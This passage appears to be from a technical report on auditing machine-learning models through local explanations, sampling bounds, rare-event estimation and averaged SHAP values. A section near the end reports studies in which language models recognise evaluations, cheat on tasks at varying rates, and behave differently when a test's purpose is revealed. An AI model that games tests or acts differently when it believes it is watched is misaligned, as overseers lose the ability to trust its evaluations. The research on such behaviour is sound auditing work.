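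Now suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. A test has a certain sensitivity, which is its chance of detecting the behavior when it is present, and a certain specificity, its chance of correctly reporting that the behavior is absent. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each. For any test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the guaranteed values satisfy

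specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The reason is clearest with a single feature, where the SHAP value is just the applicant's score minus the average score. If the score at an income of £30,000 is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the SHAP value is 0.1, whether the score rises or falls at £31,000. In general, someone could bend the model far away from the applicant until the attribution took any desired value, without changing anything nearby. The theorem therefore needs a type of model flexible enough to bend in this way, and neural networks of moderate size are.

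Because a guarantee over all possible models might not matter much for the models people actually train, the researchers in the same paper also tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each of 20 examples, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the model's output changed, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted the result. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, and results were similar for much smaller and much larger changes. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. The problem therefore also occurs in ordinary trained models, although kinds other than neural networks might behave better.

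The user can often check an explanation by changing the feature and running the model again. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues with ten features that vary together, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking a single entry on a loan form takes far fewer runs.

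Correlated features also cause problems, because equally accurate models can rely on either of two features that carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that, in the most symmetric case, the ranking of the two features reversed in about half of comparisons. An auditor should therefore not pool explanations from before and after the bank retrained its model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its method scores groups of features instead.

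Combining explanations from different methods is no safer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it provides a checklist for reporting them. An auditor should at least combine only scores produced by the same method, with the same settings and reference data.

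### How much an explanation rules out

If a model rejects a loan, the explanation "the model rejected it" is perfectly faithful but useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* to argue that an explanation must also narrow down what the model could be.

They start with what the recipient already knows, represented by a set F of functions that the model f might be. This could be all decision trees, for instance, which are models that reach a score through a series of yes-or-no questions. The recipient then learns the model's output for an applicant x₀. That leaves the functions in F that give the same output:

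F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

Next comes the explanation, which leaves only the functions that would also have the same explanation:

F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀

If the second set is smaller, the explanation has ruled something out. But it may have ruled out only a few oddities, so the definition also requires a fall in complexity. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs x₁ to xₙ and give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that matches the labels best, and average over many draws:

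Rₙ(F) = average of the largest value, over g in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict), meaning that the functions consistent with the explanation are less able to fit random labels than those consistent with the prediction alone. Otherwise, the remaining functions could still do almost anything on the other inputs.

How much a gradient reveals about a model depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. If the recipient knows that it is a weighted sum, one output and one gradient determine it completely. If it could be any differentiable function, the gradient at an input x₀ is uninformative, because any candidate function can be made to match it by changing the function only in a tiny neighborhood of x₀. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, because tiny ripples can still produce almost any permitted gradient.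 The gradient becomes informative only if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change.

The paper proves similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | steepness and its rate of change have known limits |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different output | any differentiable function, or any decision tree | the tree has limited depth |
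| SHAP values | any decision tree | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | any decision tree | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | it covers a real share of inputs, even for unrestricted trees |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | | always, for these types of function |

A SHAP explanation at x₀ depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of the other test cases in its own small region, fit any labels there, and still produce the required SHAP values. The SHAP result is the most surprising, since SHAP uses the model's behavior across much of the data.

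The explanations in the last two rows of the table are different because they describe a whole region. If the nearest rejected application really is the nearest, the model must approve every application closer than that. Practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest one, since it stops when it finds a nearby counterfactual. Developers could also make gradients more informative by stating a radius around x₀ within which the gradient changes only slowly. With that radius, gradients are informative even for functions whose only limit is on steepness.

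The paper's most important point for combining explanations is that its negative results extend to any number of them, so a thousand explanations that are each uninformative are also uninformative together. Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from explanations unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanations are stable. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

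That conclusion is too strong for some of the claims an auditor might make. SHAP values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so anyone who knows the score can work out the average, which is a fact about the whole model. Likewise, if an anchor holds 95% of the time, a risk officer can expect the same decision for about 95 of the next 100 applicants who meet its condition, provided they resemble the applicants used to measure that rate. The definition counts both explanations as uninformative because it allows the alternative function to be chosen after the test cases are drawn, and a deep tree can make exactly those cases its exceptions. The bank's model, by contrast, was already in place before next month's applicants arrived. The result is therefore only a small obstacle to rule claims, which allow for exceptions, but a serious one for absence claims, where a single exception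 may matter.

Even trees of limited depth can be very large. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. SHAP values count as informative for such trees, but they may narrow the possibilities only slightly. The definition of "informative" doesn't measure by how much, as its creators acknowledge.

### Finding other cases in the same region

An anchor's 95% is useful only if it is true. The bank controls both the model and the explanation software, and explanation tools can be rigged to make a harmful model look harmless. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what outsiders could check with only a random sample of applications, along with the model's decision and the explanation for each. A consumer group that pooled its members' letters from the bank would at best be in this position.

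In their framework, a local explanation of the decision on x is a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region of inputs around x, and gₓ is a simple local rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For an anchor, the region is everything that meets its condition, and the rule is "same decision as x". For LIME, the region is a neighborhood of x and the rule is a weighted sum with a cutoff. SHAP doesn't fit, because its values belong to no definite region. Three quantities follow:

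- The local loss at x is the share of cases in Rₓ for which gₓ gives the wrong decision.
- The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The locality λ is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region.

An explanation always looks right if the only case in its region is the one it explains, so the auditor needs other cases from the same region to check it. Suppose a region holds one application in a million. A sample of 10,000 decisions will contain, on average, 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 other cases from that region. About 99 times out of 100 the sample will contain none, and the auditor would need to sample ten million decisions to expect ten.

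If all 10,000 regions were this small, about 100 of the explanations would have one other case to compare with. Suppose ten of those hundred cases contradict their explanations. Every explanation might be wrong about a tenth of its region, which the auditor may be willing to accept, or a tenth of the explanations might be wrong about nearly all of theirs. One extra case per region can't distinguish these possibilities. With several per region, the contradictions would be scattered across many regions in the first situation and concentrated in a few in the second.

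Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With far fewer cases, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also describe a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order, so the proven minimum is close to the number of cases actually needed. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which studies a related learning problem, further supports the result on very small regions.

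How much this matters depends on how small the regions are. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that applies a linear rule inside a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 14 features, that is less than one case in a million. Image explanations probably have tiny regions too, because knowing which pixels are highlighted in one photograph helps little in explaining another.

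Anchors can be much easier to check on loan data. The earlier anchor, a credit score of 649 or less, might cover a fifth of applicants, so 10,000 decisions would include about 2,000 relevant cases. But each extra condition can shrink that number quickly. An anchor with ten independent conditions, each met by half of applicants, would cover only about ten of the 10,000 decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tables with few features.

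An auditor who can run the model on any application doesn't have to wait for suitable cases to turn up. Four hundred suitable applications from inside a region are enough to estimate a rate near 95% to within about two percentage points, even if real applications rarely fall in it. The auditor has to make those applications realistic, which is hardest where real examples are scarce, and also needs assurance that the bank uses the same model for its customers.

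Exact checks are sometimes possible when the full model is available. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) studies formal explanations that name a minimal set of facts sufficient for a prediction, and how later facts can overturn them. Checking such explanations is extremely hard in the worst case. But exact checks were feasible for small decision trees on credit, income and medical data, where the number that governs the difficulty stayed between 2 and 4. That number grew with the size of the problem only in cases built to be difficult. These results are encouraging, but Li deliberately reduced the data to a few yes-or-no facts, and a small tree is the kind of model people can most easily read without an explanation.

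## Choosing which decisions to explain, and how many

An auditor with a trustworthy way of explaining single decisions still has to choose which ones to explain. The bank may have made a hundred thousand decisions last year, and nobody will read that many explanations. The auditor therefore has to take a sample, and how they select it determines which claims the explanations can support.

### Random cases and the rule of three

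The simplest method is to draw applications at random from those the bank receives. Each kind of application then turns up about as often as it does in the input distribution, so the auditor can estimate how often a claim fails. Suppose the claim is that postcode plays no part in the model's decisions, and n random explanations contain no exception. If the true rate of exceptions were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

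(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n randomly chosen explanations include no exceptions, the exception rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred explanations without an exception therefore still allow an exception rate of up to about 1%, which was the share of applicants from the district that the loan model always rejected. A random sample of 50 explanations has about a 60% chance of missing that district, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million cases. If one of the n cases is an exception, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for a sample of 300.

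This bound holds only if the auditor states the claim before looking at the cases. Someone who notices a pattern in fifty explanations needs new ones to test it, because the first fifty were bound to fit. The auditor also has to be able to recognize exceptions. If the explanation method reveals only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses every exception of a certain kind, examining more cases won't reveal any of that kind.

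### A limit on the size of errors

Sometimes the auditor has a number for each case, such as the gap between a surrogate's score and the model's, and wants to know how large it gets. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far a circuit's output was from the whole language model's on each input. Since a good average can hide some terrible cases, they looked for an upper limit on a high percentile, such as the gap that 95% of inputs do not exceed.

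The 95th percentile of the sample is the obvious estimate, but it will be too low about half the time. They therefore go a little higher. Sort n independent measurements from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p is the percentile written as a fraction, ε is some slack, and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least that many measurements fall below the true percentile. Each measurement does so with probability p, like a biased coin landing heads, so

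chance that the limit is high enough = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the chance of at most k heads in n tosses. Solving for n gives the sample sizes below. The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that people often use for such calculations.

| Percentile | Confidence | Slack ε | Samples needed | By Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | 937 |
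| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 14,979 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 | 23,026 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 59,915 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 92,104 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 13,815,511 |

The first row is the rule of three again. With 59 samples, the position is 59, so the limit is the largest gap found, and 3/59 is about 5%. With 1,282 samples, the auditor can use the 52nd largest gap instead, which will usually be a much closer limit. The exact calculation is worth doing because Hoeffding's inequality requires more than 400 times as many samples in the last row. But none of these limits measures how bad the remaining cases are, and some claims depend entirely on the worst case in a thousand.

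The samples must also be independent. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 altered inputs to get a million pairs, but they counted only 1,000 samples for this calculation because many pairs shared an input. This made them about 92% confident in a limit on the 95th percentile, with a slack of 0.01. Likewise, an auditor who changes each of 300 applications in a thousand ways has at most 300 independent samples.

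### Variety instead of frequency

Most of 300 random explanations will look alike, and reading them takes hours. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick, which selects a small and varied set. It starts by explaining every case in a large collection with LIME and putting the results in a table W, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in explanation i, ignoring its sign. For text, the importance of a feature across the collection is

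Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a chosen set of cases V is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × (1 if Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some case i in V, otherwise 0)

The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage, c(V), where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Finding the best set can take impossibly long, so the method uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the case that raises c(V) most until it has B cases. A feature counts only the first time it appears, so coverage is "submodular", meaning that additions bring diminishing returns. For functions of this kind, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

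Suppose the auditor explains 10,000 loan decisions. Debt appears in 8,100 explanations, income in 3,600, and postcode in the 100 from the troublesome district, always with a weight of 1. The importance scores are 90, 60 and 10. The greedy method first picks an applicant whose explanation includes both debt and income, for a gain of 150. It then picks someone from the district, for a gain of 10. Two explanations are enough to reveal the use of postcode, while random selection would need about 300 for a 95% chance of revealing it.

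Those two explanations don't show that debt matters 81 times as often as postcode, though, and the rule of three doesn't apply to them because they are not a random sample. Submodular pick is a good way to discover what a model relies on, and in an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues it helped people choose the better of two classifiers, but it can't estimate rates. It can also miss differences in how the model uses a feature. If a higher income helps most applicants but hurts a few, one explanation of either kind covers income, and adding one of the other kind doesn't increase the coverage of income. The formula also doesn't suit every type of attribution. LIME names only a few features per case, but SHAP gives almost every feature some small value, so a single case could "cover" them all.

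The computation can take a long time, because the software has to explain every decision in the collection before it chooses any. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by one type of model and about ten minutes for a large image classifier. At those speeds, 10,000 explanations would take about eight hours for the first and ten weeks for the second.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, count covered cases instead of covered features. Each local surrogate applies within a certain distance of the case it explains. Their program looks for the set of at most K surrogates that covers the most cases, where each surrogate must match the model at least a required share of the time. For multi-class models on two medical datasets, the selected surrogates matched the model 90% of the time but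 covered only 40–50% of cases. Existing global methods covered every case and matched the model 70% of the time. The selected surrogates are better for an auditor who can limit the claim to the covered cases, but a claim about all patients would still need evidence from the rest.

If the auditor already knows which groups matter, stratified sampling is usually better than either kind of automatic selection. The auditor divides the applications into groups and samples at random within each. Three hundred explanations from the district and 300 from elsewhere would reveal the problem and bound the rate of exceptions elsewhere at 1%. Half of the combined sample would be exceptions, so the auditor must weight each group by its real share (1% and 99%) to estimate the overall rate. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the groups beforehand. Testing more groups also raises the chance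 that one of them looks clean by luck. If twenty groups each had exceptions at a rate of exactly 1%, on average one of them would still produce 300 clean explanations.

### Mistakes and counterexamples

Auditors often start with the decisions that a model got wrong. This is a sensible way to find faults to repair, but auditors also need explanations of correct decisions for comparison. If savings appear in 40% of the explanations for wrongly rejected applicants and in 40% of those for correct decisions, that frequency alone is no reason to blame savings for the mistakes.

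Past failures are also a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. One used prompts that had caused misbehavior in the past. The other took a uniform sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. In 13 cases where the real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the past-failure prompts 7 times, about what chance would give. But over all 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4, the uniform sample predicted the rates themselves no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

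Deliberate search constructs cases that might break the claim. It can be far more efficient than sampling. If the bank serves a hundred districts, the auditor can take one approved application, try all hundred postcodes, and be certain of finding any district that leads to rejection. One confirmed counterexample is enough to refute a strict reliance claim or an absence claim, however the auditor found it. But it doesn't show how often the claim fails, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in use. A search can also miss counterexamples because it looks for the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the same method has succeeded in finding known faults.

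### Why absence claims are the hardest

A claim that a model never does something may need an upper bound of one in a million or lower on how often it happens. By the rule of three, that takes at least three million decisions without a counterexample. Software engineers faced the same problem with aircraft control systems by the early 1990s. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. The engineers concluded that testing alone could not establish such rates.

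A loan model is much easier to test because it can process three million applications quickly. A program can also check the claim "it never approves a loan whose yearly repayments exceed the applicant's yearly income" by comparing two numbers. But if only one application in a thousand asks for such a loan, three million random applications contain only 3,000 relevant ones. Even if the model rejects all 3,000, that only bounds its approval rate for such loans at about one in a thousand. "It never rejects anyone because of their postcode" is harder to check, because somebody may have to judge the explanations. At a minute each, three million would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. For the repayment rule, the bank could add a line of ordinary code that refuses loans with repayments above income, whatever the model's output. The claim would then be about the whole system, and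 the evidence for it would come mostly from reading that line.

Recent research tries to estimate rare behavior without waiting for it to happen. Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a language model can respond differently each time to the same query. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response will show the unwanted behavior. A query that produced a harmless answer may still have had a 1% chance of producing a harmful one, and this number is far more informative than the answer itself. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest queries the share with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

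log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. They then set the share to one in 100,000 to predict the score of the riskiest query likely to appear in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

The researchers tried this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low in a third of cases are still a serious weakness for a claim that a behavior is absent. The largest deployments in the study were also only about a thousand times the size of the test set.

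An auditor could apply the same idea to the loan model by recording how close each application came to approval. But the extrapolation would fail for the district, because nothing in other applicants' scores gradually leads up to it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture how extreme cases behave.

Other methods estimate the probability of a particular output directly. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the output, then corrects for having drawn them too often. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the estimate is likely to be zero unless this method finds at least one input that causes the output. They therefore propose fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating how often that distribution would lead to the output.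 One version splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines the parts across inputs, so 1,000 recorded inputs give a million combinations. The parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so some of these combinations may never occur in the real model.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared such methods on three small language models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events. The recombination method overestimated probabilities, especially for those events. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, just as a one-in-a-million event could be six successive one-in-ten events. It was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more and included some severe underestimates.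 For an absence claim, the method that errs upward is probably the better choice, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, but a false zero could stop investigators from looking further.

These results are still far from the claims an overseer cares about. Each event was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or piece of a word), and the models had at most four layers. Checking the estimates took 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs for each type of text, and even then an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times. Checking such an estimate for a large model would take too much compute.

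### When the sample differs from use

These bounds apply only to the distribution that the cases came from. If the bank opens a branch in the troublesome district and that district's share of applicants rises from 1% to 20%, the rate of exceptions rises too. The auditor can allow for limited changes. If no kind of application becomes more than k times as common, the upper bound after n clean cases grows from 3/n to at most 3k/n, so 300 explanations and a fivefold change give a bound of 5%. No such bound exists for kinds of application that the old sample could not have included.

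*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from a public collection that was two to three years old, enough for a 95% chance of seeing any behavior with a rate of 0.003% at least once. New OpenAI models wrote fresh replies, and the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior were mostly within a factor of about 11 of those in current use. Errors were around 37 times larger for the six kinds most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, which the old conversations rarely contained. A public sample like this can support a rough claim about ordinary chat, but not one about AI agents.

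Even well-chosen cases can give wrong estimates if the test setting differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues underestimated one fault in GPT-5.4, the pointless use of web search as a calculator, by a factor of 21. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, the change in conversations since the previous model would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

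A further difficulty is that advanced language models may recognize when they are being tested, though this doesn't necessarily change how they behave. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, but notes that the company said little about the effect's size or direction.

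Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a false one shifted its results in opposite directions. An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this pattern. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, which reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%, so an auditor cannot assume that the effect carries over between models.

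More test cases won't correct this kind of bias. If a model cheats only when it sees no sign of a test, three million clean results from obvious tests put no useful bound on how often it cheats in real use. Explanations of those decisions could be perfectly faithful and still describe reasons that apply only during tests. Random samples of real use are much better. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in simulated deployment as in the live service. But samples of past use can't show what a model would do in a new situation, such as the first time somebody gives it access to a bank's payment system.

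## Averaging feature attributions

Once an auditor has explained a sample of decisions, the most common next step is to average the explanations. With 300 loan decisions and a SHAP value for each entry on the form, the auditor can ignore the plus and minus signs and take the mean for each entry across the decisions. This gives one number for income, one for debt and so on, which software usually draws as a ranked bar chart. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists recent uses of these averages in research on drinking water, invasive plants, concrete and dementia. One group used them to pick the top 20 of 48 biological measurements for predicting how far a person's body has aged.

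To define the average exactly, take a model f and an input x with d features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from randomly drawn real cases. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output from revealing feature i after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The mean absolute SHAP value over n cases is then

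Iᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ |φᵢ(xₖ)|

The average has to use absolute values because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. If the features are independent, a feature's signed SHAP values average exactly zero over the distribution used to fill in missing feature values, however much the model relies on that feature.

### What local values showed about tree models

The best-known case for combining SHAP values concerns models made of many decision trees, which are popular for data in tables. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues made it in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a preprint later published in a journal as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). One of their models predicted mortality from 79 features of people in an American health survey. With that many features, the formula for a single SHAP value has more than 10²³ terms, so general-purpose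 software has to estimate the value from a sample of them. Their program, TreeExplainer, instead follows each path down a tree once and tracks what share of the sets S would lead to each endpoint, which gives the exact value in a manageable time. These values contain no sampling error, but they may still not measure what the auditor wants to know.

Besides a bar chart, the researchers made a summary plot with a row for each feature and a dot for each person. Each dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its color shows whether the feature is high or low. Many medical tests had a low average but a long tail of dots far to the right, for the few people whose abnormal result sharply raised their predicted risk. There were no such tails to the left. The researchers noted that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long.

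A bar chart hides these tails because it combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. The loan model that rejects everyone from one district is an extreme example. Suppose it approves 70% of applicants from elsewhere, with an approval scored as 1 and a rejection as 0. If we treat the rest of the form as a single feature, independent of postcode, the SHAP value of postcode is about −0.84 for a district applicant who would otherwise have been approved. The mean absolute value over all applicants is only about 0.014, a thirtieth of the figure for the rest of the form. On a summary plot, the district would appear as a small cluster of dots far to the left.

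Other plots showed how features combine. A dependence plot has a dot for each person, with a feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other. The SHAP values for systolic blood pressure varied among people with the same pressure, and coloring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. The researchers also introduced SHAP interaction values, which split a feature's SHAP value into its main effect and its share of the joint effects with each of the other features. These showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was largest around age 60. Being male raised the predicted risk at every age, so this change with age was hard to see in the ordinary SHAP values.

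The monitoring examples are the most relevant to an overseer. The researchers took a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, attributed its error on each procedure to its features, and plotted these values over time. Partway through a simulated deployment, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The problem wasn't visible in the overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms clearly showed when the swap began. Another plot showed a spike in the error from the general anesthesia feature, which they traced to a temporary and previously unnoticed configuration fault in the medical records system. A third showed the atrial fibrillation feature slowly going from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staff changes had altered how long one heart procedure took.

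These results are impressive, and the last two were real problems that the researchers had not planted. But the results came from looking at the spread of the local values or breaking them down by age or date. A single average for each feature would have shown very little of this.

### Two models with the same averages

Even in a tiny model, the averages can leave out what an auditor most needs to know. Take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and compare the models

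f = x₁ × x₂ and g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

In g, raising x₁ from −1 to +1 always raises the output by 1. In f, the same change raises the output by 2 when x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1. So "a higher x₁ leads to a higher output" is always true of g but true of f only half the time.

The SHAP value of x₁ in f is the average change in output from revealing x₁ before x₂ and after it. If x₁ comes first, the average output stays at zero, because the unknown x₂ is as likely to be −1 as +1. If x₁ comes second, the output moves from zero to x₁ × x₂. The average of these two changes is 0.5 × x₁ × x₂, and x₂ has the same SHAP value by symmetry. In g, the SHAP values are 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂.

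| x₁ | x₂ | Output of f | SHAP values in f (x₁, x₂) | Output of g | SHAP values in g (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Every SHAP value in the table is 0.5 or −0.5, so both features have a mean absolute value of 0.5 in both models. The signed averages are all zero. A bar chart of either average would therefore be identical for f and g. The two models also have the same output and the same explanation for the first row.

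The full set of local values does distinguish f from g. When x₁ is +1, its SHAP value is always 0.5 in g, but in f it can be 0.5 or −0.5, depending on x₂. A dependence plot for f would show two separate groups of dots above x₁ = +1, like the vertical spread in the blood pressure plot. Interaction values show the difference more clearly because they assign all the credit to the pair in f and none in g. Averaging main effects and interactions separately would preserve the distinction.

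### A zero for a feature the model uses

An auditor who finds postcode at the bottom of the bar chart, with a mean absolute SHAP value of zero, cannot conclude that the model ignores it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature can affect the model's output even when its exact SHAP value is zero for every possible real case. In their example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. One feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, but the model's output there clearly changes with that feature.

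This can happen because the calculation replaces some of a case's values with values from other cases, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. Combining one ring point's first coordinate with another's second usually gives a point off the ring. The model's outputs at those points affect the SHAP values, so someone can choose those outputs to cancel the real effect. The researchers found their example by computer. Since SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, standard optimization software can keep the SHAP values at zero on the real data while making two real outputs as different as possible.

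We can work through a smaller example of the same kind by hand. Suppose the only real inputs are the four in the table below, all equally common. The model returns x₁ when x₂ is zero and −3x₁ otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, revealing x₁ first means averaging over x₂, which is zero half the time. The average output is therefore (1 − 3)/2 = −1, a change of −1. Revealing x₁ second moves the output from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Yet the output equals x₁ on all four real inputs. An auditor who dropped the feature with the lower average would remove x₁, which determines every real output, and keep x₂, which is not needed.

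Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the auditor looks at SHAP values on the extended support, meaning every combination of values that the features take separately. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these points, the model does not depend on it at any of them. The proof is short for two features. Write v₁ for the average output once only x₁ is known, v₂ for the same with x₂, and v₀ for the average with neither. A SHAP value of zero for x₁ means that

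f(x₁, x₂) = v₂(x₂) + v₀ − v₁(x₁)

If this holds for every combination, we can average both sides over x₂. The left side becomes v₁(x₁), and the right side becomes a constant minus v₁(x₁). So v₁ is constant, and f depends only on x₂. The averaging step fails on the ring because the equation holds only at the real points, and the average includes other points.

To fix this, the auditor first shuffles each column of the data separately, so that one applicant's income ends up beside another's debt, then computes and averages the SHAP values on the shuffled table. In the four-input example, the mean absolute value of x₁ rises from 0 to about 0.5. The fix needs no change to the SHAP software. The researchers also prove a version of their result for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for estimating SHAP values. That version holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true values, as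 long as the sample is large enough for its output to stabilize.

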